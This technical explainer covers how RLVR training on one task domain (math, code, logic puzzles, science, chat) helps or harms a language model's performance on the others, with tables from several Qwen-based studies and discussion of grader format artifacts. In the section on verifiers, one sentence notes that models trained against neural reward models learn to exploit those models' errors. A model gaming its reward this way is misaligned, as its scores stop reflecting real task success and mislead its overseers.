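# Cross-domain transfer and interference in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

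## How a language model is trained on several kinds of checkable task

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the right ones more probable. Developers use RLVR to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They started with mathematics and programming, because the answers are easy to check, and have since added science questions, logic puzzles, instructions with checkable constraints and the use of software tools. Each of these families of tasks is called a domain and has its own data and checking program. The domains share one set of parameters, so training on one can improve the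 model's performance on another (transfer) or worsen it (interference).

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on how it trained a family of open models. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a neural network trained on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a function that returns a fixed positive number for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Its training set already covered two domains, mixing about 15,000 math problems with about 15,000 instructions.

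The Chinese AI company DeepSeek then applied the idea on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training a model this way raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company started from a base model, which has only been pretrained. Other developers start from an instruct model, which has been tuned further to follow instructions, and this choice affects transfer.

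### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current model samples a group of answers, with enough randomness that they differ. The verifier scores every answer. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group, and uses them to update the model's parameters. The next step repeats this with the updated model and new prompts.

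Most of the research on cross-domain effects uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO does without that network and takes the average score of the group as the expectation. For answer i with reward r_i, the advantage is

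```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which multiplies the variance by N/(N−1) for a group of N answers (*SPPO*, 2026). With eight answers, the advantages become +1.62 and −0.54.

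Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its old value, typically by more than about 20%. Many recipes also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop this penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that it exists to keep the model within the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier's accuracy isn't limited to such a region.

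Liu and colleagues also omit the division by the standard deviation, because dividing changes how much each question counts in the objective. In their variant, Dr. GRPO, the two advantages in the example are +0.75 and −0.25.

When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time and about 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Across 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates, they estimate that 44% of groups are unanimous. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports the effect in actual runs, where a hard prompt contributed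 to an average of 2.14 updates per run and an easy one to 5.26.

The answers in a larger group are less likely to all receive the same reward, but they take more compute to generate. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16, while many academic experiments use only eight or even five.

### What checks the answers

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents Guru, a corpus of about 92,000 problems in six domains: math, code, science, logic, tables, and "simulation", which means working out a program's output or input without running it. Three kinds of verifier assign the rewards, which are always 1 or 0.

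Verifiers check math, logic, simulation and table tasks by matching answers. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags. The verifier extracts the text there, standardizes the notation and compares it with the reference answer. For math, a symbolic algebra program also accepts an answer if its difference from the reference simplifies to zero, so (x+1)² passes when the reference is x²+2x+1. A correct answer outside the marked place gets no reward, so the reward depends on format as well as reasoning.

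For code, the verifier runs the model's program against test cases, and the program must pass all of them to earn the reward. Guru uses at most eight test cases per problem, with a limit of 30 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory.

Science answers are often phrases or short explanations that strict matching would wrongly reject. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a small judging model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to decide whether an answer agrees in meaning with the reference. This makes the reward depend on a neural network again. The DeepSeek-R1 team had refused to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Comparing an answer with a reference is a narrower task than a general reward model performs, but the judge still makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues treat their science data and its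 verifier as noisier than the rest. They kept a science question only if a strong model's success rate on it exceeded a weak model's by at least half. After this and their other difficulty filters, 3,600 of the 31,700 questions remained.

Adding instruction following requires few changes to the training setup. The Tulu team wrote one checking function for each type of constraint, such as a limit on length. Rewards can also be partial. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model on one set of logic puzzles for the fraction of cells it filled in correctly, because at the start of training it often failed to solve a whole puzzle. With partial credit, a nearly correct grid gets a higher advantage than a mostly wrong one, whereas a strict verifier would give both a reward of 0.

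In multi-turn tool use, the model issues a call, such as a flight search or a calendar change. A simulated environment executes the call and returns the result, and the model continues from there, sometimes with new requests from a simulated user. At the end, a program typically checks whether the environment is in the state a correct solution would leave, for example with the right booking made and nothing else changed. Some verifiers instead compare the calls and their arguments with a reference list, which is simpler but can reject a correct solution that used different calls. In the simplest setup, the whole exchange earns a single reward, which may have to cover dozens of decisions rather than one answer as in a math problem, and the update applies only to the tokens the model produced, not to the text the tools returned.

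### Several domains in one objective

Liu and colleagues write the goal of this kind of training as the expected reward over a distribution of questions. With several domains, drawing a question amounts to picking a domain d with probability p_d and then a question within it. The expectation splits in the same way:

```
J(θ) = Σ_d p_d · J_d(θ)
```

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J_d is the expected reward on domain d. The mixture weights p_d are the proportions in which the trainer draws prompts from each domain, and they add up to 1. If all rewards are 1 or 0, J_d is the model's accuracy on that domain's training questions, and J is the average of these accuracies weighted by p_d.

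The developer sets these weights, sometimes unintentionally, by choosing how much data of each kind goes into the pool. After filtering, Guru contains 54,400 math problems and 3,600 science questions, so sampling uniformly from the corpus gives math a weight of about 0.59 and science about 0.04. In the weighted sum, a one-point gain in math accuracy offsets a loss of about fifteen points in science. For their transfer experiments, Cheng and colleagues instead took 3,000 problems from each of the six domains, which makes every weight one sixth.

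Mixed training keeps several domain weights above zero throughout a run, so its batches contain prompts from several domains. Sequential training sets one weight to 1 and the others to 0, then switches to the next domain after some number of steps, continuing from the last checkpoint.

The weights in the formula reflect how many prompts are drawn from each domain, so a domain supplies fewer usable updates than its weight suggests if, in most of its groups, every answer gets the same reward. Also, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the quantity its updates increase is no longer exactly this sum.

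### Transfer, interference and forgetting

Transfer from domain B to domain A is the model's accuracy on A after training on B, minus its accuracy on A before that training. If a model solves 60% of a set of math problems before training only on code and 65% afterwards, the transfer from code to math is +5 percentage points. Negative transfer is also called interference. Training on code can improve a model's math even when training on math makes its code worse.

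Forgetting is a kind of interference in which a model loses something that an earlier training stage taught it. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures it by training a model on one domain, then on a second, and subtracting the model's accuracy on the first domain before the second round from its accuracy afterward. Transfer is calculated the same way, but here the starting model has already been trained on the domain being tested. A base model that loses coding ability during math training shows interference. If it had gained that ability in an earlier round of training on code, the loss would also be forgetting. *DeepSeekMath* reports an example from pretraining, which uses no rewards. A small model scored 25.0% on a coding test after a stage of training on code and 12.2% after a further stage on math.

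Two other comparisons often go by the same names. To find out whether training on B first helps or hinders later learning of A, Yang and colleagues compare a model trained on B and then A with a model trained on A alone. A negative difference means that accuracy on A ended lower than it would have without B, not necessarily that it ever fell. In mixed training, there is no point "before" the other domain, so the natural baseline is again a model trained on one domain alone. A reported gain or loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it was measured against.

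### The recurring benchmarks

Researchers measure these changes on test sets separate from the training prompts. Accuracy usually means the share of problems that a single sampled answer solves, averaged over several samples if the test is small. Pass@k is the share that at least one of k sampled answers solves, and it serves as a rough gauge of what a model can reach at all. The same few tests come up again and again:

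- MATH500 consists of 500 competition-style mathematics problems of mixed difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions, each from a written description, and runs them against tests.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) does much the same with entry-level programming tasks.
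- LiveCodeBench collects contest programming problems by date, so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data.
- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; many studies use its 198-question "diamond" subset.
- Knights-and-Knaves puzzles describe people who always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out who is which.
- Zebra puzzles give a list of clues from which the solver fills in a grid, such as who lives in which house and owns which animal.
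- IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, for instance a minimum number of words.
- IFBench tests the same skill with constraints unlike IFEval's, to catch models that have only learned the familiar ones.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right arguments, in single requests and over several turns.

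## What training on one domain does to the others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train several copies of a model, each on one domain, and test every copy on all the domains. Three research groups have done this with Alibaba's open Qwen models. Their results for code conflict, but in most of their runs, math scores rose whatever the training domain was, while logic puzzle scores rose a lot only after training on the same kind of puzzle.

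### How the three groups set up the experiment

Cheng and colleagues ran GRPO separately on the 3,000-problem sample from each of Guru's six domains, with 16 answers per problem. They started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B and continued each run until accuracy stopped rising. They tested the model on 13 tasks every ten steps and reported results from the checkpoint with the best average. This rule favors checkpoints that do well everywhere, so it can hide interference that begins later in a run.

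Li and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B as starting points for training on math, code and puzzles. Their math data came from DeepScaleR, a general collection of problems, and CountDown, a game in which players reach a target number by arithmetic, using each given number exactly once. The code data was a single set of 12,000 programming problems. The puzzles came from Knights-and-Knaves and Logic Puzzle Baron, a set of grid puzzles. They trained on each math and puzzle dataset alone and in pairs, so their results also show transfer between tasks within a domain.

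Yang and colleagues used a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 examples from each of four domains. Their science data are multiple-choice questions, and their logic data are Knights-and-Knaves puzzles. Another domain, which they call "puzzle", mixes 36 other puzzle types. They sampled eight answers per problem, went through the data 15 times, and compared accuracy at the first and last training steps. None of the three groups trained on tool use.

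### Math improves after almost any training

The table shows the changes Yang and colleagues measured, in percentage points. Each row is a training domain and each column is a test.

| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Knights-and-Knaves (logic) | 36 puzzle types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
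| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised MATH500 scores by 18 to 26 points. Training on Knights-and-Knaves logic puzzles, which contain no algebra or geometry, helped almost as much as training on math. Math training, however, raised the logic score by only 9 points. The model scored 97.7% on the logic test after training on logic, but no more than 33% after training on anything else.

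The pattern in the table is more reliable than the size of the gains. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same Qwen3-4B-Base with their own evaluation setup, and it scored 71.6% on MATH500 before any reinforcement learning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it started at about 40% and reached only 66.3% after training on math. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to present answers it could already find. The science column raises the same doubt, because guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, but the model started at around 10% and was still below 20% after math training.

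Li and colleagues also found that training on puzzles improved math performance. Their base model's MATH500 score rose from 56.4% to 68.4% after training on Knights-and-Knaves and to 69.0% after training on Logic Puzzle Baron, compared with 76.0% after training on DeepScaleR's math problems. With the instruct model, training on Knights-and-Knaves led to a slightly higher score than training on DeepScaleR, 73.2% against 72.6%. Training on code, however, lowered the base model's score to 50.8%.

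Cheng and colleagues found that training on other domains improved performance in math, code and science at both model sizes. Scores rose much more on the easier tests (MATH500, HumanEval and MBPP) than on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

### Logic puzzles mostly need their own data

In Cheng and colleagues' study, models improved little on logic, simulation and table tasks unless they trained on those tasks directly. The 32B model was a partial exception, since it improved modestly on table tasks after training on other domains. The published heatmap rescales each test's results separately, so its colors show which training worked best on a test but not by how many points.

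Cheng and colleagues' 7B model, trained on all six domains including Zebra puzzles, scored 39.4% on those puzzles. Two publicly available 7B models that other developers had trained on math from the same Qwen2.5 base scored 1.0% and 0.6%. The gap was similar at 32B, where Cheng and colleagues' model scored 45.2% and the other developers' models scored 0.5% and 1.2%.

Li and colleagues report large gains on puzzles, but these probably reflect the base model learning to give its answer in the required form. Training on DeepScaleR raised its average on two puzzle tests from 9.07% to 24.08%, and training on CountDown raised it to 21.13%. Most of this increase comes from the Zebra test, where the model started at 0.27% and rose to 20% or 30% after any kind of training. Code training raised its Zebra score to 31.24%, and the instruct model scored 31.50% with no reinforcement learning.

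The results on Knights-and-Knaves are closer to those of the other two studies. Training on DeepScaleR's math problems raised the base model's score from 17.86% to 26.71%, while training on the puzzles themselves raised it to 94.29%. The instruct model went from 10.14% to 25.00% after DeepScaleR and to 99.14% after Knights-and-Knaves. Math training therefore transfers somewhat to logic, but the gain is small compared with that from training on the puzzles.

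Transfer can be just as weak within a domain. Training the base model on Logic Puzzle Baron left its Knights-and-Knaves score at 16.60%, slightly below where it began. Training on DeepScaleR's math problems did not improve the base model's score on CountDown, another math task (1.05% before and 0.04% after), whereas training on CountDown's own data raised it to 76.61%. Li and colleagues found that the base model's CountDown answers often broke the rule that every number must be used exactly once.

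These results suggest that logic appears to need its own training data partly because the table compares a narrow logic test with a broad math test. The Knights-and-Knaves test puzzles are exactly the same kind as those in the training set, so a model that masters one procedure can score close to 100%. MATH500 covers many kinds of problem, and no single procedure solves them all.

### Code gains in some studies and loses in others

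The largest interference in the three studies is the effect of CountDown training on code. It cut the average score of Li and colleagues' base model on two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, from 67.46% to 29.59%. The HumanEval score alone fell from 70.12% to 23.78%. Training on DeepScaleR raised the HumanEval score to 82.00% but cut the MBPP score from 64.80% to 39.20%.

Training the instruct model on the same CountDown data lowered its coding average from 72.87% to 70.54%, a loss of about 2 points, compared with 38 for the base model. Since the two versions have the same architecture and pretraining, the damage depends on what the model has learned before the run begins, not just on which two domains are involved.

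Training on code affected the two versions in opposite directions.

| Test | Base model, before → after code training | Instruct model, before → after code training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.40 → 50.80 | 69.00 → 72.00 |
| CountDown | 1.05 → 0.04 | 24.35 → 22.59 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 → 6.67 | 13.33 → 16.67 |
| Knights-and-Knaves | 17.86 → 13.85 | 10.14 → 17.57 |
| Zebra | 0.27 → 31.24 | 31.50 → 32.14 |

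The instruct model improved on four of the five tests, and the base model got worse on four. Several of these changes are tiny, and on AIME each is one problem out of 30. The differences are clearer on MATH500 and Knights-and-Knaves. Li and colleagues attribute the base model's losses to the rigid structure of the code data, which they say made the format of its answers to other tasks inconsistent, so the grader could not extract them. If so, the model may have lost little of its ability to reason about math.

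The other studies don't support a general rule that math training harms code. Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B base model on other domains, and its HumanEval and MBPP scores rose. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems, and its HumanEval score rose from 58.5% to 82.9% and its MBPP score from 44.1% to 61.1%.

Yin and colleagues' results also show that measured transfer can depend on when the model is tested. In a run that stopped after one pass through the same math problems, the model scored only 7.3% on HumanEval, which would suggest that math training severely interferes with coding. After five passes it scored 81.1%, which would suggest strong transfer. Yin and colleagues explain the early scores mainly by how quickly each run learns the response format.

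### Pretraining as an explanation

Training on puzzles improves math, but training on math does little for puzzles. Cheng and colleagues propose that this difference comes from pretraining. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so it had already learned the relevant facts and methods but did not use them reliably. Reinforcement learning on any domain makes the model more likely to work through a problem carefully and finish with a clear answer. This helps with math because the model already has the underlying knowledge. It helps less with a large Zebra puzzle if the model has no workable method for solving one and must learn it by training on puzzles.

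Yang and colleagues give the same explanation for Qwen3. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which math scores rose even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. A model can't learn mathematics from a reward that carries no information about correct answers, so those gains must have come from something the model already had. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

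None of these studies measured pretraining exposure, such as how many logic puzzles or math problems were in the Qwen models' training data. The researchers inferred it, partly from general knowledge of what such corpora contain and partly from the transfer results themselves. Yang and colleagues, for example, conclude from the smaller and less even gains on GPQA that the pretraining data probably covered science less fully than math. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't serve as evidence that exposure explains the gains, because it is based on those gains.

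The explanation also doesn't easily account for differences within a domain. Cheng and colleagues saw much less transfer to AIME than to MATH500, though both are math benchmarks. Transfer may depend on how close the model already is to solving a particular problem, and pretraining exposure is only one factor in that. This version is easier to test, because a researcher can sample many answers from the model before RL training and see which problems it ever solves.

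### Does the trained model solve problems that the base model can't?

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can help test whether reinforcement learning teaches new methods or only makes existing abilities more reliable. If it only improves reliability, the trained model should do better with one attempt per problem, but the base model should catch up with many. If training has taught a new method, the trained model should stay ahead. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that base models do catch up, and concluded that current training doesn't add new reasoning abilities.

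Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Guru-7B and Guru-32B, which they had trained on their whole corpus. Both models were trained on math as well as Zebra puzzles, so the curves compare the kind of improvement in each domain and do not measure transfer between the two.

On AIME 2024, Guru-7B outperformed its base model when given few attempts per problem, but the base model overtook it at 64 attempts. On Zebra puzzles, both Guru-7B and Guru-32B solved problems that their base models did not. Guru-7B stopped improving at about 32 attempts, while Guru-32B was still improving at the largest number tested. The pretraining explanation predicts this contrast between old ability in math and new ability in puzzles.

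The larger Guru-32B, however, stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts. Its pretraining also covered math, so exposure alone does not determine whether the base model catches up. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model may find new lines of reasoning more easily during training.

The curves are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the base model catches up partly because training makes a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts add less. During roughly the first 160 steps of Guru-7B's training, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply, as did the randomness of the model's output. Raising the sampling temperature afterwards recovered some of the lost pass@k. Second, a base model that doesn't know the answer format of a Zebra puzzle will fail on all its attempts, even if its reasoning is sometimes right. Cheng and colleagues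 advise caution in treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do.

### Improving math with chat prompts

If a model already has math ability, training that contains hardly any math should be able to bring it out. Yin and colleagues tried this with ordinary chat prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with a school project. No verifier can check the answers to such requests, so they used a reward model, which scores responses without a reference answer.

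Their design separates the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. All the runs in the table below started from Qwen3-4B-Base and made 15 passes over about 5,000 prompts. They used Proximal Policy Optimization rather than GRPO, with one answer per prompt. The AIME column averages three years of the contest. AlpacaEval 2 tests conversation by having another language model choose between the tested model's response and a reference response, with a correction for length.

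| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

Training on chat nearly matched training on math with a verifier on MATH500 and HumanEval. Math training had a small advantage on AIME and a larger one on MBPP. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 81.0% on MATH500 after chat training and 82.4% after math training.

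Training on a thousand chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4%, which was well over half of the total gain, and the HumanEval score to 83.5%. So little data seems unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics, especially since only about 4% of the prompts in the full chat set concerned mathematics or statistics. This argument is weaker for code, because 24% of the prompts were about technology and computing.

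Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on MATH500 by cause. The base model made reasoning errors on 26.6% of the problems and formatting errors on only 1.8%. After chat training, reasoning errors fell to 20.0%, so better formatting doesn't explain these math gains, though it might explain those in Yang and colleagues' study. The model reasoned better, but on this evidence it may only have been using what it already knew more consistently.

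The AIME results are compatible with that reading. The math-trained model solved almost twice as many problems as the base model with a single attempt, but with 32 attempts it solved 38.9% against the base model's 33.3%. The chat-trained model solved 36.7% with 32 attempts. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model overtook both trained models, but by only two or three problems.

Yin and colleagues note another possible explanation for the success of chat training: a good reward model may itself favor correct and well-reasoned answers. The trained model may then learn some sound reasoning from the reward, even without a verifier. The experiment shows that math gains don't require math prompts or an explicit check of correctness, but it doesn't show that any reward would produce them.

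Conversation depended much more on the training. Training on math problems with a verifier brought the AlpacaEval score to 29.9%. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only about 4 points, but when chat prompts also replaced the math problems, the score reached 61.2%. As with logic puzzles, training on other domains helps, but far less than training on the domain itself. A simple explanation is that a verifier does not reward the qualities that AlpacaEval measures. Lack of pretraining exposure is an unlikely reason, because web text is full of advice, explanation and discussion.

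### Improving math with puzzles alone

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used no math problems in reinforcement learning. They trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had learned mathematics in pretraining and instruction tuning but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, on four kinds of puzzle from Simon Tatham's collection, such as Bridges.

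The model could solve none of these puzzles at first, so a verifier would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. They took these solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model and kept only the ones that solved the puzzle. They then used reinforcement learning with an algorithm related to GRPO that works on whole answers instead of single tokens. They tested the model on AIME 2025 and OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

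| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Same, with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

Puzzle training helped with math, but most of the improvement on AIME came from imitation, which raised pass@1 from 9.4% to 27.0%. Reinforcement learning then added less than 3 points. The imitated solutions came from a much more capable model, so imitation could have passed on a style of reasoning that the student would not have found by itself. On OlymMATH-Hard, reinforcement learning raised pass@32 from 23 problems to 29, but pass@1 hardly changed.

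To find out what had transferred, the researchers trained a classifier to label each stretch of reasoning by its function, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Before puzzle training, the model's answers to OlymMATH-Hard contained almost no hypotheses or backtracking. After the model imitated the puzzle solutions, its math answers contained both, along with far more checking.

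Reinforcement learning then strengthened some of these habits and weakened others. The longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking grew from 3.2 stretches to 6.6. The model proposed hypotheses 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that it had become good at choosing the right approach to the training puzzles, so trying alternatives only slowed it down. On hard math problems the first approach often fails, and a model that rarely backtracks is less likely to recover.

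They tried to prevent this loss with a bonus for unusual correct answers:

```
reward = verifier's reward + 0.1 · z     (correct answers only)
```

Here z measures how unlikely an answer is under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, compared with the other correct answers to the same puzzle. The calculation uses only the 100 least likely tokens, because most tokens in a long answer are predictable. It also limits z to between −2 and +2, so the bonus can't exceed 0.2.

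With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level and the model solved 36 problems instead of 29 within 32 attempts. This is weak evidence of an improvement. Both versions solved 20 of the same problems, while 16 were solved only with the bonus and 9 only without it. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance almost one time in four. There is also little evidence that backtracking explains the difference. On the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, just 3 of its 24 successful answers contained one of the recovery patterns the researchers were looking for.

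The study still makes the pretraining explanation more specific. The puzzles contained no mathematics, and Maniparambil and colleagues chose a starting model with some mathematical knowledge, so they interpret the gains as better search and checking over existing knowledge. On this account, methods of search and checking transfer between domains, and these can be new to the model even if the mathematics is not. That would explain how pass@32 could rise in a domain that pretraining had covered.

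A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to models that differ only in how much mathematics their pretraining data contained. Yin and colleagues came closest when they repeated their runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Math training raised its MATH500 score by 3.2 points and its HumanEval score by 1.8, compared with 8.2 and 24.4 for Qwen3-4B-Base. The explanation predicts smaller gains for a model whose pretraining left less to draw out. But the Llama model was also smaller and had already gone through instruction tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

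## When a measured gain or loss is about format, difficulty or noise

If a model scores 70% on a coding test before training on math and 60% afterwards, it may have become worse at programming. It may also be writing equally good programs in a format the grader can't parse, or the two scores may differ by chance. The drop may also depend on how hard the math problems were, in which case other math data would not have changed the coding score. The single-domain comparisons don't separate these possibilities, and some of the largest changes they found probably have little to do with reasoning.

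### Answers the grader can't read

Before a grader can judge an answer, a program called an extractor has to find it in the model's text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this step affects scores by scoring the same outputs twice. The outputs came from three 7B base models and four models that another group had trained from them with RLVR, all answering multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The first scoring used extractors copied from public code, most of which look for a letter inside a box, the notation that math training rewards. The second used an extractor that accepted a clearly stated answer either in a box or in ordinary text.

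On one question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the correct answer was B, and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model. Over 500 questions from the same test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with a more tolerant one. Across all the comparisons Lyu pooled, switching to the tolerant extractor reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so about 82% of the original gain was a change in where the model wrote its answer. When language models replaced the tolerant extractor on a sample of the responses, the figure was 77%.

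These percentages depend on the prompts and extractors that Lyu chose. On the same outputs, the measured gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor but 1.0 point with one that also searches the text for letters. For a 32B model trained with another recipe, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, with a wide margin of error. Its base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. Format is therefore a bigger concern for small base models, which supply most of the evidence on cross-domain transfer.

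Yang and colleagues' science results show the problem without any rescoring. Qwen3-4B-Base started between 8% and 11% on GPQA, well below the 25% that guessing would earn if every answer were readable. The score is a product of two quantities:

```
score = share of answers that are readable × accuracy on the readable ones
```

If the readable answers were right at least a quarter of the time, no more than 43% of the answers can have been readable when the score was 10.7%. After math training the score was 19.6%, which a guessing model would reach with 78% of its answers readable. The whole nine-point gain could therefore come from answering in the expected form more often. The same goes for the model trained on logic puzzles, which finished at 21.5%. (The limit of 43% would be higher if misleading options pushed the model's accuracy below chance.)

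Training on science questions brought the score to 36.9%, which guessing can't explain. But the starting model may already have had some of the necessary knowledge and failed to state its choice. The science training data were also multiple-choice, so training taught the answer format as well as the content.

Rewarding format alone can produce large gains. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports an experiment in which the model earned a reward whenever the verifier could find a final answer, right or wrong. Performance improved by about 29% on MATH500 and 11% on average over several math tests. Rewarding correct answers improved performance more, so format explains a large part of that improvement but not all of it.

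Format can also explain some of the odder results in Li and colleagues' study. Training on code alone raised the base model's Zebra score a lot, possibly because the Zebra test requires the solution in JSON, a structured text format that programmers use.

Some coding losses seem to come from the prompt format rather than lost programming ability. Li and colleagues gave the model three worked examples before each MBPP problem but none before a HumanEval problem. After one training run on math and puzzles together, HumanEval fell from 70.12% to 25.00% while MBPP stayed at 64.80%. A model that had forgotten how to program should have done worse on both. However, training on the CountDown number game alone cut MBPP to 35.40%, even with the examples.

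### The text around the question

A prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds each question, including instructions on how to respond. Li and colleagues trained their models with a template that requires reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. They then took the two models trained on Knights-and-Knaves and tested each with three templates: the one from training, Qwen's default chat template, and a blank one.

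| Starting model and test | Training template | Qwen chat template | Blank template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, MATH500 | 73.20 | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| Instruct, HumanEval | 74.39 | 32.93 | 51.22 |
| Instruct, Knights-and-Knaves | 99.14 | 62.71 | 41.57 |
| Base, MATH500 | 68.40 | 69.20 | 72.80 |
| Base, HumanEval | 60.37 | 63.78 | 60.98 |
| Base, MBPP | 51.80 | 64.40 | 3.00 |
| Base, Zebra | 30.69 | 0.56 | 16.18 |

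Changing the template lowered the instruct model's MATH500 score by 71 points, almost twice the drop that CountDown training caused in the base model's coding average. The parameters are the same across each row, so the model can't have lost its mathematical ability. Its output was not generally incoherent either, since it still solved 63% of the logic puzzles with the Qwen template. The math grader probably failed to find many of its answers, although Li and colleagues do not separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

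The table also suggests that the template explains some of the apparent interference between puzzle training and coding. With the training template, the base model's MBPP score fell from 64.80% to 51.80% after puzzle training, but the trained model scored 64.40% with the Qwen template. The drop on HumanEval is harder to attribute to the template, because the trained model scored between 60% and 64% with every template, down from 70.12% before training. Neither comparison is exact, because the untrained model's scores come only from the training template.

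### Harder training problems

"Math training" can mean easy exercises or competition problems, and the choice affects performance in other domains. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 200 steps on two versions of Guru's math data. One was unfiltered, and the other excluded problems that a weaker model nearly always solved, problems that a stronger model never solved, and many that the stronger model solved fairly easily. The scores are each run's best within the 200 steps.

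| Test | Unfiltered math | Harder math | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on harder problems improved math performance but lowered the score on the easier coding test. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps of this training, and HiTab accuracy after about 150. The table gives each run's best score, so it leaves out most of that collapse, and the gap at the end of training was probably larger than 9 points.

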